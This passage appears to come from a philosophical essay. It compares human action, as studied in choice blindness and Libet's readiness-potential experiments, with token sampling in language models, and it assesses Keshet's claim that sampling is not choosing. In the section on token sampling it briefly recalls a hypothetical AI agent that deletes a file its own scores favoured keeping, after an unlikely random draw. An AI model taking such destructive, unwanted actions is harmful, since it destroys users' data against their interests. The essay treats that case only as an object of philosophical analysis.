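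Afterwards, an interviewer asked participants what they thought of the experiment, then whether anything had seemed odd, and finally described the trick and asked if they had noticed anything like it. Those who said yes could try to pick out the swapped pictures, and the researchers counted correct picks even if the person also made wrong ones. By this generous count, people detected at most 26 percent of the swaps. If the interview had ended after the question about oddities, it would have added only one detection to those made during the experiment.

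Even these figures may overstate how often unsuspecting people notice a swap, because someone who has caught one starts looking for others. Excluding all rounds after a person's first detection lowered the detection rate significantly.

Participants had two seconds, five seconds, or as long as they liked to look at the faces. Unlimited time helped, but people still caught no more than 27 percent of swaps on the spot, even when the faces looked quite different. Whether the two faces were similar made no overall difference. Of the people who missed every swap, 84 percent said they would have noticed such a thing if someone had tried it on them.

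The team had already found the effect in computer-based experiments, where the total detection rate was 19 percent with abstract patterns, and 32 and 37 percent with faces. In one of these experiments, eye tracking confirmed that participants had looked at the pictures both before choosing and while explaining their choices.

*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents choice blindness as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's work. The method fixes the main weakness of the stocking study, in which Nisbett and Wilson knew that position had influenced the group but not which shoppers it had influenced. Johansson and colleagues knew exactly which face each person had picked in each round, but they learned nothing about why. Because the trick began after the choice was made, it could expose a false explanation but not reveal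 the true one.

### Reasons for the rejected face

Participants also explained three ordinary choices, so the researchers could compare explanations of choices people had made with explanations of choices they hadn't. Raters scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which kind they were reading. One would expect people to be briefer, vaguer and less sure when defending a face they had just rejected.

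Reports about the swapped faces and reports about the others scored alike on all three scales, with averages near the middle. They were about equally long, at 38 characters for the swapped faces and 33 for the others. Neither "I don't know" nor laughter, a possible sign of nerves, was more common after a swap. The only difference was that people questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but they did so in only 5 percent of those reports.

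Some participants gave explanations that fit only one of the two pictures. One who had picked a blond woman might say that he chose her for her dark hair, which only the woman in the picture he was now holding had. Another might say "because she smiled" while holding a picture of a solemn face. He was describing the face he had chosen, so he seems to have kept his original reason despite the swap. Many explanations fit either picture because they mentioned something everyone has, such as a nose or a personality.

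Johansson and colleagues raise a radical possibility, which they don't claim to have shown. If people explain choices they never made as easily as choices they did make, perhaps they invent their explanations in both cases, and we need proof before treating any explanation as truthful. Similar wording in the two kinds of explanation is weak evidence for this, since an honest witness's testimony can match a practiced liar's in length, detail and confidence. The researchers also couldn't sort the explanations of ordinary choices into genuine and invented ones. When someone holding the face she chose says she chose it for its eyes, we can't tell from her words where the reason came from.

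### Jam, morals and votes

People also fail to keep track of things other than faces. *Choice Blindness* (2006), a dissertation from Lund University, describes a supermarket experiment in which shoppers tried two jams or two teas and said which they preferred. The researchers secretly switched the contents, then had the shoppers sample their "choice" again and explain it. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Researchers have since applied the method to voices and textures, and Wu's 2026 study compares people with language models.

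The best-known extension of choice blindness research is to moral and political attitudes. Experimenters alter people's answers to a questionnaire, then ask them to justify the altered answers. Swedish researchers reported that people could reverse moral positions moments after stating them, and that the method could shift how people intended to vote.

However, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no change in voting intentions when they tried the method with political statements in Argentina, both face to face and online. They also found that people were less confident about the altered answers than about their real ones, even when they didn't object to the change. Some opinions were easy to manipulate and others very hard, depending on how strongly people agreed with a statement and how sure they were.

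Choice blindness is apparently strongest with unfamiliar options that people have little reason to care about. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe et al., 2025) cites a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate noticed about 85 percent of the swaps. In another study, people noticed almost every change to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam.

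A swap cannot alter the choice it follows, but it may influence the next one. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, start from earlier findings that people come to like an option more after wrongly accepting it as their own choice. The findings are mixed, and Grassi and colleagues cite Taya and colleagues' own experiment as evidence against the effect. They suspect that people in the studies that found the effect had simply changed their minds or partly forgotten what they chose.

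People may not notice when their opinions change. Nisbett and Wilson review an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which students wrote essays against their own opinions. Students who believed they were free to refuse moved toward the view they had defended. When the experimenters asked these students what they had thought a week earlier, the students reported their new opinion.

### Did people notice after all?

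All the detection rates above depend on people speaking up, but people can notice something and keep quiet. Grassi and colleagues tested for this using a computer. In their first experiment, 41 people looked at pairs of color photographs and picked the one in each pair they thought had scored higher in a contest. In eight of thirty rounds, the screen then showed the rejected photograph for five seconds before the participant explained the choice.

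Participants reported 56 percent of the swaps as they happened. The researchers then revealed the deception, handed out a sheet with all the pairs, and asked which ones the computer had swapped. People picked out about 83 percent of the swaps they had not reported, and on average they wrongly picked fewer than one pair each. Ten participants had reported no swaps during the experiment, and they did as well on the sheet as everyone else. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. One participant reacted to the first two wrong pictures with words like "Huh? I did not choose that" and then gave reasons for choosing them.

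If these people knew that the picture wasn't the one they had chosen, they weren't confabulating, because confabulation has to be sincere. They would have been playing along, as a new employee might defend a decision she didn't make because her manager seems to expect it. Their answers then wouldn't be evidence that people are mistaken about their own reasons.

In the second experiment, which used black-and-white photographs of faces, participants who didn't report a swap seem more often to have missed it. They reported 60 percent of the swaps but later identified only 29 percent of the rest, and they also mistakenly picked more pairs that had not been swapped. About a quarter of all the swaps went unmentioned both during the experiment and afterwards.

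Grassi and colleagues also measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened when the wrong picture appeared, whether or not the person reported it, and the researchers take this as further evidence that people knew about the swap. Another team had seen the same reaction and attributed it to mental effort without awareness. The second experiment gives some support to that interpretation, because the pupils widened even at swaps that people neither reported nor later identified. A widened pupil shows that the mismatch registered somewhere in the nervous system, and the drop in confidence in Argentina suggests the same, but neither proves that the person could have reported it.

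It is hard to say how far this undermines the original card trick. Participants there caught far fewer swaps, and they had no computer to blame for a mistake. They also had several chances to speak up afterwards, and many were surprised or even disbelieving when told about the swaps. But a memory test may reveal that people noticed swaps they didn't mention in an interview. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that adolescents detected about 10 percent of swaps at the time and over half when the researchers asked afterwards. The later answers may overstate what people noticed, though, because someone who has just heard about the trick may work out which pictures were swapped.

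Forgetting doesn't explain choice blindness either. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014), 88 people rated how likable they found various faces on a ten-point scale. The researchers then showed them some ratings that were off by three points and asked them to explain their reasons. Participants didn't object to about 41 percent of the false ratings. But when the researchers admitted the manipulation and asked for the original ratings, participants repeated the false one in only 3 percent of cases. Most of them evidently still had some memory of their original ratings but didn't use it when explaining the false ones.

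One reason people don't report a swap in choice blindness experiments is that they trust the experimenter. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues staged a computer crash in the middle of the task. An actor posing as a researcher came to fix it and behaved either competently or incompetently. At the next swap, 44 percent of the people who had met the incompetent researcher pressed a button saying that they had chosen the other card, compared with 11 percent of those who had met the competent one. By the last swap, the difference had shrunk and was no longer statistically significant.

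The groups had only about 26 people each, but two further experiments, one of them online with 442 people, found a similar short-lived effect when participants heard or read beforehand that the researchers weren't very competent. Marchant and colleagues suggest that a swap produces a faint signal that something is wrong, and that people speak up only if the signal passes a threshold. On this account, people who trust the experimenter have a high threshold and may blame their own memory. In the two later experiments, people who distrusted the researchers also raised slightly more false alarms, as expected if their threshold was lower.

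How researchers question people also affects how many swaps they detect. Marchant and colleagues cite work by Claire Petitmengin's group in which people detected 33 percent of swaps under the usual procedure, but 80 percent when an interviewer guided them through how they had made the choice. Since careful questioning can largely remove the failure to notice swaps, that failure seems to reflect a habit of not checking more than a fixed limit on self-knowledge.

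### The right face in the wrong place

Many scientists think that the brain routinely compares what a person intended with what happened. According to these "comparator" models, a match gives the person the sense that she did it, and a mismatch signals an error. Choice blindness looks like a problem for such models because people accept the result despite an obvious mismatch. The problem is smaller if many of them privately notice the mismatch, since noticing it requires a comparison.

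Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) gave the models a harder test in *The right face at the wrong place*. Eighty people saw pairs of faces for three seconds. Images of face-down playing cards then covered the faces, and participants dragged a cursor to the card covering the face they preferred. In some rounds, the computer switched the faces while they were covered. In others, it forced the cursor off course so that it landed on the wrong card. In a third set, it did both, so the cursor landed on the wrong card but the face that appeared there was the one the participant wanted.

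People accepted the wrong face 77 percent of the time when only the faces were swapped, and 27 percent of the time when only the cursor was misdirected. When both were manipulated, people rejected the face they had wanted 59 percent of the time, with high confidence. With no manipulation, they rejected their chosen face less than 2 percent of the time.

Reluctance to complain probably doesn't explain on its own why people stayed silent after an ordinary swap. The same people had a button for saying they preferred the other face, and they used it freely when the cursor malfunctioned. Some of them, though, may have been content with either face.

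If the comparison between intention and outcome were decisive, people should have kept the face they wanted however it arrived. The brain may still make that comparison. Someone who has seen two strangers for three seconds remembers them poorly but has a very good sense of where her hand was going, so it is reasonable for her to rely more on the movement. Vogel and colleagues consider an explanation of this kind, in which the brain gives more weight to the more precise signal, and a cruder one, in which people follow a rule of thumb that a misdirected cursor means a wrong choice. Their data don't show which is right.

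The forced cursor intervenes earlier than the card trick does, after the person has decided but before her movement reaches its target. It therefore disturbs how she carries out her choice as well as the result she sees afterwards. Whether any of these disturbances amounts to a deviant causal chain is a separate question.

At the end of the session, participants chose again between some of the same faces. People who had wrongly rejected the face they wanted were about 2.6 times less likely to choose it the second time. Accepting the wrong face after a forced cursor error had a similar effect. The ordinary swap, the closest of the three to the original card trick, had no statistically significant effect on later choices.

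## Do conscious intentions come too late to cause movements?

Experiments on the timing of conscious intentions examine the last second or two before a movement, and they might show that a choice came about in the wrong way. Choice blindness cannot show this because it sets in after a person has chosen. The timing experiments bear on conscious initiation, the condition that a conscious intention must start the movement. A critic who thinks that language models have no conscious intentions might use this condition to deny that the models act. But if people's movements begin without a conscious intention, a defender of the parity argument can reply that people fail the condition too.

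### Libet's clock

In 1965, Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke found that electrical activity over the brain's motor areas slowly builds up for a second or more before people move voluntarily. This build-up is called the readiness potential. To see it clearly, researchers record this activity before many movements, line up the recordings at the moment of movement, and average them.

Benjamin Libet wanted to know whether people are aware of intending to move for all of that time. *Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983) reports results from five college students. Each watched a spot of light circle a round screen like the second hand of a clock, but completing a turn every 2.56 seconds. The student waited for one full turn and then, whenever she felt like it, quickly bent the fingers or wrist of her right hand. In most sessions, the experimenters told her to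 let the urge come by itself, without planning. Electrodes on her scalp recorded brain activity, and others on her forearm registered when the muscle became active. A few seconds after moving, she reported where the spot had been when she first became aware of wanting to move. She did this forty times in each series.

The researchers also tested how accurately people can time events with this method. In some series, they applied a faint electrical pulse to the student's hand at unpredictable moments and asked when she had felt it. On average, the students reported a time about 50 milliseconds before the actual pulse.

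In most series where students said every movement was spontaneous, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active. The students reported first wanting to move about 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active, roughly 350 milliseconds after the readiness potential began. Correcting for the error with the pulses changes the 200 milliseconds to 150. The gap between the readiness potential and the reported wish was wider, about 800 milliseconds, in series where students had planned some movements ahead. In five of the spontaneous series, it averaged only 87 milliseconds by the main measure.

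Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain "decides" to initiate the movement, or at least to prepare to initiate it, before the person is aware of any decision. Much of the later dispute is about whether the brain is already initiating the movement at that point or only preparing to.

Libet and colleagues still left room for conscious control of movement. The wish to move came early enough for the person to cancel the movement, and students described urges they had suppressed. The researchers called this a conscious "veto", and allowed that people might also consciously initiate actions they deliberate about first. But the veto may itself begin unconsciously. Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013), in *There Is No Free Won't*, let people choose between pressing a key quickly and briefly holding back, and found that earlier brain activity predicted which they would do.

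### How noise can look like a decision

Libet and colleagues anticipated the objection that brain activity might vary at random, with the brain committing to move only when the activity reaches some threshold, at about the time the person becomes aware of wanting to move. They replied that something would still have to start pushing the activity toward the threshold when the readiness potential begins, so the brain would have initiated the movement first.

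Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, showed that nothing special needs to happen at that point. In their model, a single quantity, *x*, represents activity in the motor system. It changes slightly at each small step of time, and the brain commits itself to moving when *x* reaches a threshold. The change at each step is:

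Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| x | The current level of activity | Starts at 0 |
| Δt | The length of one step | 0.001 |
| I | Urgency, a constant push toward moving that comes from knowing one is supposed to move fairly soon | 0.11 |
| k | Leak, the rate at which activity drains away | 0.5 |
| ξ | Noise, a new random number at each step from a bell curve centered on zero | Varies |
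| c | The strength of the noise | 0.1 |
| β | The threshold | 0.298 |

Without noise, *x* would rise until the leak canceled the push, at I/k = 0.11/0.5 = 0.22. It would stay there, below the threshold, and the person would never move. Without the push, *x* would fluctuate around zero, and the noise would seldom raise it to the threshold of 0.298. The push therefore brings *x* near the threshold, and the noise determines when *x* reaches it. Since *x* keeps most of its value from one step to the next, it rises and falls slowly.

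A simpler process, without the push and the leak, shows why averaging backwards from the movement turns these waves into a ramp. A total starts at zero, and each toss of a fair coin adds one for heads or subtracts one for tails. A "movement" happens when the total first reaches 3. Five tosses can come out in 32 equally likely ways, and the total reaches 3 in seven of them. Four of the seven begin with three heads, so their last two tosses don't matter. The table lines up all seven at the moment of movement, as researchers do with brain recordings.

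| Tosses | 5 before | 4 before | 3 before | 2 before | 1 before | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHH (four cases) | – | – | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| THHHH | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| HTHHH | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| HHTHH | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Average of all seven | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The average stays near zero and then climbs to 3, although the coin was fair throughout. The climb appears because the table includes only runs that reached 3, and every run must pass through 1 and 2 to get there. Every run in the table had a total of 1 two tosses before the movement, but anyone who saw a total of 1 and predicted a movement two tosses later would be wrong three times out of four, because both tosses would have to be heads.

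Schurger and colleagues repeated Libet's task and chose the push, leak and threshold that best fit how long people waited before pressing a button. The same values reproduced the shape of the readiness potential until 150 milliseconds before the press. The researchers propose that the brain commits to moving at about that point, which is also when their participants, on average, reported first wanting to move.

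Schurger and colleagues also tested a new prediction. In some trials a click told participants to press the button at once. If activity is always rising and falling, it will sometimes be near the threshold when the click comes, and the response should then be faster. The fastest third of responses did follow a build-up that had begun before the click, even though the clicks were unpredictable. The researchers excluded the few trials in which participants said they had been about to press anyway.

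This is good evidence that a build-up can occur without a decision to move at that moment, but Schurger and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove that the readiness potential consists of random fluctuations. Among other simplifications, the model treats each trial as independent, whereas people who waited a long time on one trial tended to do so on the next. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, later replaced the model's noise with noise that is correlated over time, as real brain noise is.

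Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, found that trial-to-trial variation in brain activity shrank more before movements that people timed themselves than before movements made on instruction. The accumulator model could reproduce this only with the extra assumption that the noise itself decreases before a self-timed movement. Self-timed movements may therefore also depend on something more orderly than chance.

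### Choices with and without consequences

If random fluctuations produce the readiness potential, it should be weak or absent when people have a reason to choose one option over another. *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 18 people who saw pairs of charities and pressed a left or right key. In some blocks, they chose which charity they would like to give $1,000. In others, both charities received $500 whichever key they pressed.

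Participants took the consequential choices seriously. They needed 2.3 seconds on average, compared with 1.0 second for the inconsequential choices. Their choices matched their earlier ratings of the charities 91 percent of the time when the choice was consequential and 52 percent of the time, which is close to chance, when it was not. A clear readiness potential preceded the inconsequential choices, but the readiness potential before the consequential ones was not significantly different from zero.

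Showing that a signal is absent is harder than showing that it is present, and the first analysis of the consequential choices was inconclusive. Maoz and colleagues had to change the stretch of recording used as the baseline before they found moderate evidence that there was no readiness potential. Five of the 18 participants still showed a significant ramp before consequential choices, compared with 14 before inconsequential ones. Slower decisions don't seem to explain the difference, since it remained when the researchers compared the faster half of participants in the consequential condition with the slower half in the inconsequential condition.

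The task also differs from Libet's. His students chose *when* to make one particular movement, whereas these participants chose *which* key to press and responded as soon as they had decided. Even so, the results make it risky to extend Libet's conclusion from arbitrary choices to choices people make for reasons.

### When does the brain commit itself?

The coin example suggests that a better test of when the brain commits to a movement is whether the early build-up differs between occasions when people go on to move and occasions when they don't. In *The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement*, Jeay-Bizot and colleagues (2026) ran this test with a slideshow of nature photographs. In some trials, participants pressed a button whenever they wanted the next picture. In others, the picture changed by itself after a delay similar to the ones participants chose. The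 researchers then trained programs to identify the type of trial from brain recordings.

The averaged recordings showed the usual early build-up before a button press, but the programs could not reliably distinguish the two kinds of trial until about 100 milliseconds before the press. When the researchers used a common older method, which compares activity just before a movement with activity earlier in the same trial, the programs seemed to predict movements much sooner, but they did the same with simulated noise that contained no sign of a coming decision. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues compare the readiness potential to the weight that people gain before going on a diet. The gain is easy to see in an average over many dieters, but it doesn't show when any of them decided to diet.

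Reviewers for the journal *eLife* praised the comparison but questioned how much it proves. The study had 15 participants, and its main claim depends on finding no difference. Programs that detect the large signals around a button press might miss fainter ones half a second earlier, and there were signs of some success before the last 100 milliseconds. Each prediction also used the preceding half-second of recording, so a successful prediction 100 milliseconds before the press may have relied on activity from as early as 600 milliseconds before it. One reviewer added that the two kinds of trial differed in whether the person moved, which is not the same as whether she intended to move.

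Jeay-Bizot and colleagues also point out that brain activity that predicts a movement half a second ahead might be a commitment, or it might be a growing inclination that the person could still abandon. A good deal of early prediction is therefore compatible with late commitment. To support the view that commitment comes early, researchers would have to show that the early activity makes the movement hard to stop. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment that suggests otherwise, in which people could still cancel a movement until about 200 milliseconds before it.

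There is also evidence that the brain commits to a movement early. *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice* reports that activity across the cortex predicts what the animals will do several seconds ahead. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues object that the comparison recordings came from trials that also ended in a movement. They concede that scalp electrodes might not detect an early commitment in individual neurons.

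For spontaneous hand movements, late commitment now seems better supported than early commitment. The main evidence for early commitment was the ramp in averaged brain activity, but random fluctuations could also produce that ramp.

### When does the person become aware?

Libet's argument also depends on knowing when people become aware of wanting to move, which the clock may not measure well. His students reported moving about 85 milliseconds before the muscle became active. Neuroscience News describes a study in which training and instructions changed when people reported an intention, while the readiness potential began at about the same time. Without certain training, participants could barely identify their intentions. The instruction to watch for an urge may therefore help create the experience that the experiment is meant to time.

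Other researchers interrupt people and ask whether they were already preparing to move. This "probe" method has produced results that conflict with the clock's, as Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2023) noted in *The readiness potential and antecedent pupil dilations reflect two distinct aspects*. In one 2008 probe study, people were already thinking about moving 1.42 seconds before they did. By that measure, awareness begins during the slow build-up, far earlier than the clock indicates.

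Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, combined probes with brain recordings. The build-up before a probe was not related to whether people said they had been aware of preparing to move, but a change in brain rhythms over the hand's motor area shortly before the probe was. Computer modeling suggested that people can, when asked, partly sense how far the random activity has built up. Gavenas and colleagues conclude that the start of the readiness potential is not the start of a conscious intention.

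Probes can also change what people do. A 2019 paper, also called *Probing for Intentions*, found that probes made people act about 300 milliseconds sooner. Merely requiring people to report on their intentions reduced the size of the readiness potential. The 200-millisecond figure therefore describes what people say under Libet's procedure and may not show when an intention became conscious.

### What would follow for the right-way condition

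If the early reading is right, the brain commits to a movement a third of a second before the person is aware of wanting it, so the urge that Libet's students reported did not start their movements. But the students still seem to have acted intentionally. They understood the task, agreed to do it, bent the correct hand, and sometimes held back. On this reading, the parity argument succeeds against the conscious-initiation condition, at least if that condition requires an urge just before the movement.

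The argument would not affect other production conditions. A student would presumably have kept her hand still if someone had told her that the electrodes were giving her shocks, so her movement was sensitive to reasons. The causal theory itself also does not require her to be aware of her intention at that instant.

A critic could also deny that the students failed the test. Before each movement, the student consciously intended to bend her hand at some point in the next several seconds. If that intention started the movement, consciousness came first, and the later urge only determined when she moved. In the accumulator model, such an intention could have its effect through the push toward the threshold.

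On the late reading, the brain commits to moving at about the same time as the reported wish. Libet's measurements then don't show that conscious intentions arrive too late, and the defender of parity loses this evidence. But an intention that arrives in time may still not be the cause, and Schurger and colleagues leave open whether the feeling of an urge affects the movement. They suggest that people estimate fairly accurately when their brains commit to moving, and such an estimate could be correct without causing anything.

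The defender may do better with a minor observation in Libet's paper. Three of the five students said that a few of their movements surprised them because they had not been aware of wanting to move. If these movements were intentional, then some intentional movements are not consciously initiated, however the dispute about timing is resolved. But there were few such movements, and the students may have had urges that they forgot. A critic could also say that we should hesitate to call a movement intentional if it surprises the person who makes it.

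The late reading also implies that if noise determined when the student moved, none of her reasons explains why she moved at that moment rather than half a second later. This doesn't seem to count against her having acted, because she had a reason to bend her hand but no reason to prefer one moment to another, and she had been told not to look for one. Similarly, Larry's wish for a haircut explains why he went to the barber's, but it needn't explain which foot he put through the door first.

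### Neural noise and token sampling

Chance also affects what a language model writes when each token comes from a random draw. As in the late reading of Libet's experiment, something that is not random limits what chance can do. The push toward the threshold makes it likely that the student will press the button soon, and the model's scores make it likely that the next word will fit. The draw rarely matters when the scores give one word a 98 percent chance, but it decides between two words with equal chances.

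Chance usually settles something different in a language model than in Libet's task, where the movement was fixed and only its timing was open. The model produces a token at every step, and the random draw settles which one. The inconsequential choices between charities are a closer parallel, because something also had to settle which key the person pressed. Schurger and colleagues suggest that fluctuations might play a similar part when someone who is slightly hungry and slightly thirsty reaches for a muffin or a cup of coffee.

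The noise also enters at different places. In the accumulator model, it is part of the process that leads to movement, and with these settings the person would never move without it. In a language model, the random draw comes after the network has computed its scores, and the model still produces text at a temperature of zero, when there is no draw.

It is hard to see why the source of randomness should decide whether something acts, even if neural noise belongs to the person in a way that the random draw does not belong to the model. Someone who tosses a coin to choose between two restaurants uses an outside source of chance and still goes to dinner intentionally. She chose to toss the coin, whereas a model does not normally set its own temperature, but Libet's students didn't choose how noisy their brains were either.

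Random fluctuations in the brain and random draws in a language model can both have lasting effects. A fluctuation in the brain fades over a second or two, and the person can still cancel the movement until shortly before it starts. Each draw in a language model is new, but the selected token joins the text and changes the scores for everything that follows. The model cannot take a token back, so it can change course only by writing more tokens, for example by rejecting a plan it has just sketched in its chain of thought.

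The comparison supports the defender of parity least when a random draw goes against strong scores. In the earlier example, an AI agent's scores favored keeping a file, but the agent drew the command to delete it. The human counterpart would be a random fluctuation that made someone do something she had good reason not to do. The charity experiment doesn't provide an example. People chose against their earlier ratings in about 9 percent of the consequential choices, but they may have changed their minds or found the two charities almost equally good. Evidence that noise settles arbitrary choices covers only cases where the outcome makes no difference by the person's own standards. It gives no reason to think that an unlikely draw with serious consequences is an ordinary case of intentional action.

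### Keshet on sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that drawing tokens at random does not amount to choice of any kind. Joseph Keshet, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, is concerned with moral responsibility, which demands more than intentional action does. His argument runs as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
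2. Such an agent needs thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, and it must be able to take its actions as its own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have neither such thoughts nor this ability.
5. So language models are not morally responsible for anything.

Keshet explains the second line by comparing a person with a thermometer. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken if there isn't one, but a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is faulty rather than mistaken, because its reading means something only to the people who use it. He thinks language models are like the thermometer.

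His point about sampling supports the fourth line. A model can give different answers to the same question, which may look like choosing among alternatives, but Keshet argues that randomness makes the output less predictable without making the model its author. He argues much the same about models that reason at length before answering. Such a model might write several solutions and keep the most common one, but in his view it doesn't recognize anything as a *reason* to prefer that solution.

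Keshet is right that randomness does not turn an output into a choice, since a roulette wheel's outputs are random and it chooses none of them. Randomness doesn't make a person's movement her own either. If noise settled when Libet's student bent her hand, the movement was still hers, but something other than the noise must have made it hers. By the same reasoning, sampling is not evidence for or against the view that a language model chooses. Keshet's conclusion does not depend on sampling, because he counts always taking the top-scoring token as one way to run a model, and he would deny that a model run this way is responsible for what it writes.

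Keshet could accept all of this, since he says that free will does not depend on chance. He contrasts a person who deliberately deceives someone with a person who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. Libet's student is more like the deceiver in the respect that matters to him, because she had committed to moving her hand and could have explained why she was doing it. Keshet can therefore answer the parity argument by citing her commitment as the difference between her and the model, but the contrast between sampling and choosing adds nothing to that answer.

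His other grounds for denying that models respond to reasons are weaker. He writes that statistical correlations govern their behavior "rather than reasons-responsive control", but a process can be both statistical and responsive to reasons. The accumulator model describes a person's movement statistically, yet she would still stop if she had a reason to. Researchers can test whether a language model's output changes appropriately when the reasons change.

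Keshet also describes training as learning to predict the next token in human text, without sampling. Developers now commonly add reinforcement learning, in which a model samples whole answers or courses of action and training makes the successful ones more likely. Keshet's account therefore covers only part of how models acquire their abilities, although reinforcement learning does not show that a model commits itself to anything.

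One of Keshet's examples does not depend on how models learn or select tokens. A model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises, and in another justify breaking them. Keshet says the model cannot reconcile the two or treat either as binding. People contradict themselves too, but he thinks they can recognize a commitment as their own and either stand by it or give it up.

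## Do these findings show that human action is deviant?

Psychologists have found people denying what influenced them, defending choices they never made, and moving before they noticed a wish to move. These findings count against a production condition only if the behavior came about in the wrong way and was still intentional. Many of them concern only what people said afterwards, so we first need to separate those from the findings about how the behavior came about.

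### Four versions of Larry

Larry, who wanted both a haircut and a cream soda when he went to Gus the barber, could be in any of four situations.

| Situation | What happens | Did he go in intentionally? |
|---|---|---|
| Misreport | Larry goes for the haircut. A week later he sincerely tells a friend that he went for the soda. | Yes |
| Unnoticed influence | Larry goes for the haircut, but he would have put it off if the sunshine hadn't cheered him up. He never thinks about the weather. | Yes |
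| Different reason | Larry walks in believing that he is there for the haircut. In fact only the soda moved him, and he would have stayed home without it. | Yes |
| Wayward route | The thought of a haircut excites Larry so much that he trips and tumbles through Gus's open door. | No |

Only the version with the tumble is deviant in Davidson's sense. Larry's wish for a haircut gave him a reason to go through the door and caused him to go through it, but he didn't go in on purpose. In the other versions, he decided to go and walked there, and he would have turned back if he had seen a "closed" sign. He is mistaken only about why he went, or unaware of part of the explanation.

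The man who poisoned Charles resembles the Larry who only wanted the soda, because he was already wrong about his motive when he acted. The clerk who said the file she deleted was a duplicate is harder to classify, because she may have believed this when she deleted it or come to believe it only when her manager asked.

### Sorting the stockings, the faces and the fingers

Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers favored the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings and denied that position had mattered. Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, think the denial may have been correct. The shoppers tended to examine the pairs one at a time from left to right. If a shopper preferred each new pair as long as it seemed no worse than the one before, she would end up choosing the rightmost of the identical pairs. The order would determine which pair she examined last, but she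 would still be choosing by judging quality, as she said. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who sees one apartment a day from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that choice.

On this account, position is an unnoticed influence that works through the shopper's own reason. But if every shopper had followed the rule strictly, all of them would have taken the last pair, and not all did. Some may have imagined a difference in quality. Others may have reached for a pair for no reason and thought of its softness afterwards, which would make their choice arbitrary and their report false. The interviewers asked for reasons only after the choice and didn't ask whether people had compared the pairs in turn, so nobody knows how many shoppers did each. In any case, shoppers who settled on the rightmost pair then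 named that pair, so their choice led to their answer without any deviation.

The card trick with photographs gives no reason to think anything went wrong when the participant pointed to a face, since the swap came later. If he had one reason for his choice and gave another while holding the wrong picture, he misreported his reason. Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, raises the possibility that people in these experiments had no reason at all, and made one up because they assumed they must have had one. That seems too strong, since the experimenter had asked for the more attractive face and people presumably picked the one that attracted them more. They may have had no further reason, though, and their wording doesn't help settle whether they did. In a 2006 follow-up, Johansson and colleagues found very few differences between explanations of swapped and unswapped choices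 when they compared how often particular words came up and applied a statistical measure of similarity in meaning.

The later experiment with a misdirected cursor did interfere between choice and outcome. When the computer pushed the cursor to the wrong card, the participant failed to get what she intended, whereas deviance requires that she get it by the wrong route. That happened when the computer also switched the faces, because the two manipulations canceled out and she ended up with the face she wanted. Her case is like that of the gunman whose missed shot set off the wild pigs. She too had already acted intentionally, by dragging the cursor, and the experimenters caused the odd part of the route.

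Libet's students had agreed to bend a hand or finger whenever they chose, and this standing intention is the most plausible cause of each movement. If random fluctuations in the brain determined the timing, they were a further influence that the students didn't notice. If, before a student felt an urge, her brain activity had already determined that she would move, and she later said that the urge made her move, she misreported the cause. The movement would be deviant only if it escaped her control, as the climber's grip did when he became unnerved. But the students could feel an urge and still hold back. The few movements that surprised the students who made them are more likely to be deviant, because an intention to move soon might have set off a twitch. The clock readings cannot show whether the students could have stopped those movements.

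### Causes that people would not accept as reasons

This sorting assumes that people usually act on their reasons and are sometimes mistaken about them. Some psychologists and philosophers have doubted this assumption.

The psychologist Daniel Wegner argued in *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002) that the feeling of having willed a movement is an inference, which people make when a thought about the movement comes just before it and fits it, and no other cause is obvious. In an experiment he ran with Thalia Wheatley, a participant and an accomplice together moved a cursor over pictures of small objects while the participant heard words through headphones. At certain points the accomplice alone stopped the cursor on an object named by one of the words. Participants felt more strongly that they had intended the stop if they heard the word a few seconds before it than if they heard the word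 half a minute before or just afterwards.

If Wegner is right, feeling that you caused an action doesn't prove that you did. But a feeling that misleads people in a rigged case may still be correct in ordinary ones, and there are other ways to check whether a thought made a difference. In *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, Shanks and Newell give the example of a light switch. Someone who wants light will press the switch if she believes it works, but not if she learns it has been disconnected. Changing the belief changes the behavior, which is how scientists usually identify a cause. Shanks and Newell concede that this is harder to show for reasons people give after a decision, because they may have come up with those reasons only when asked.

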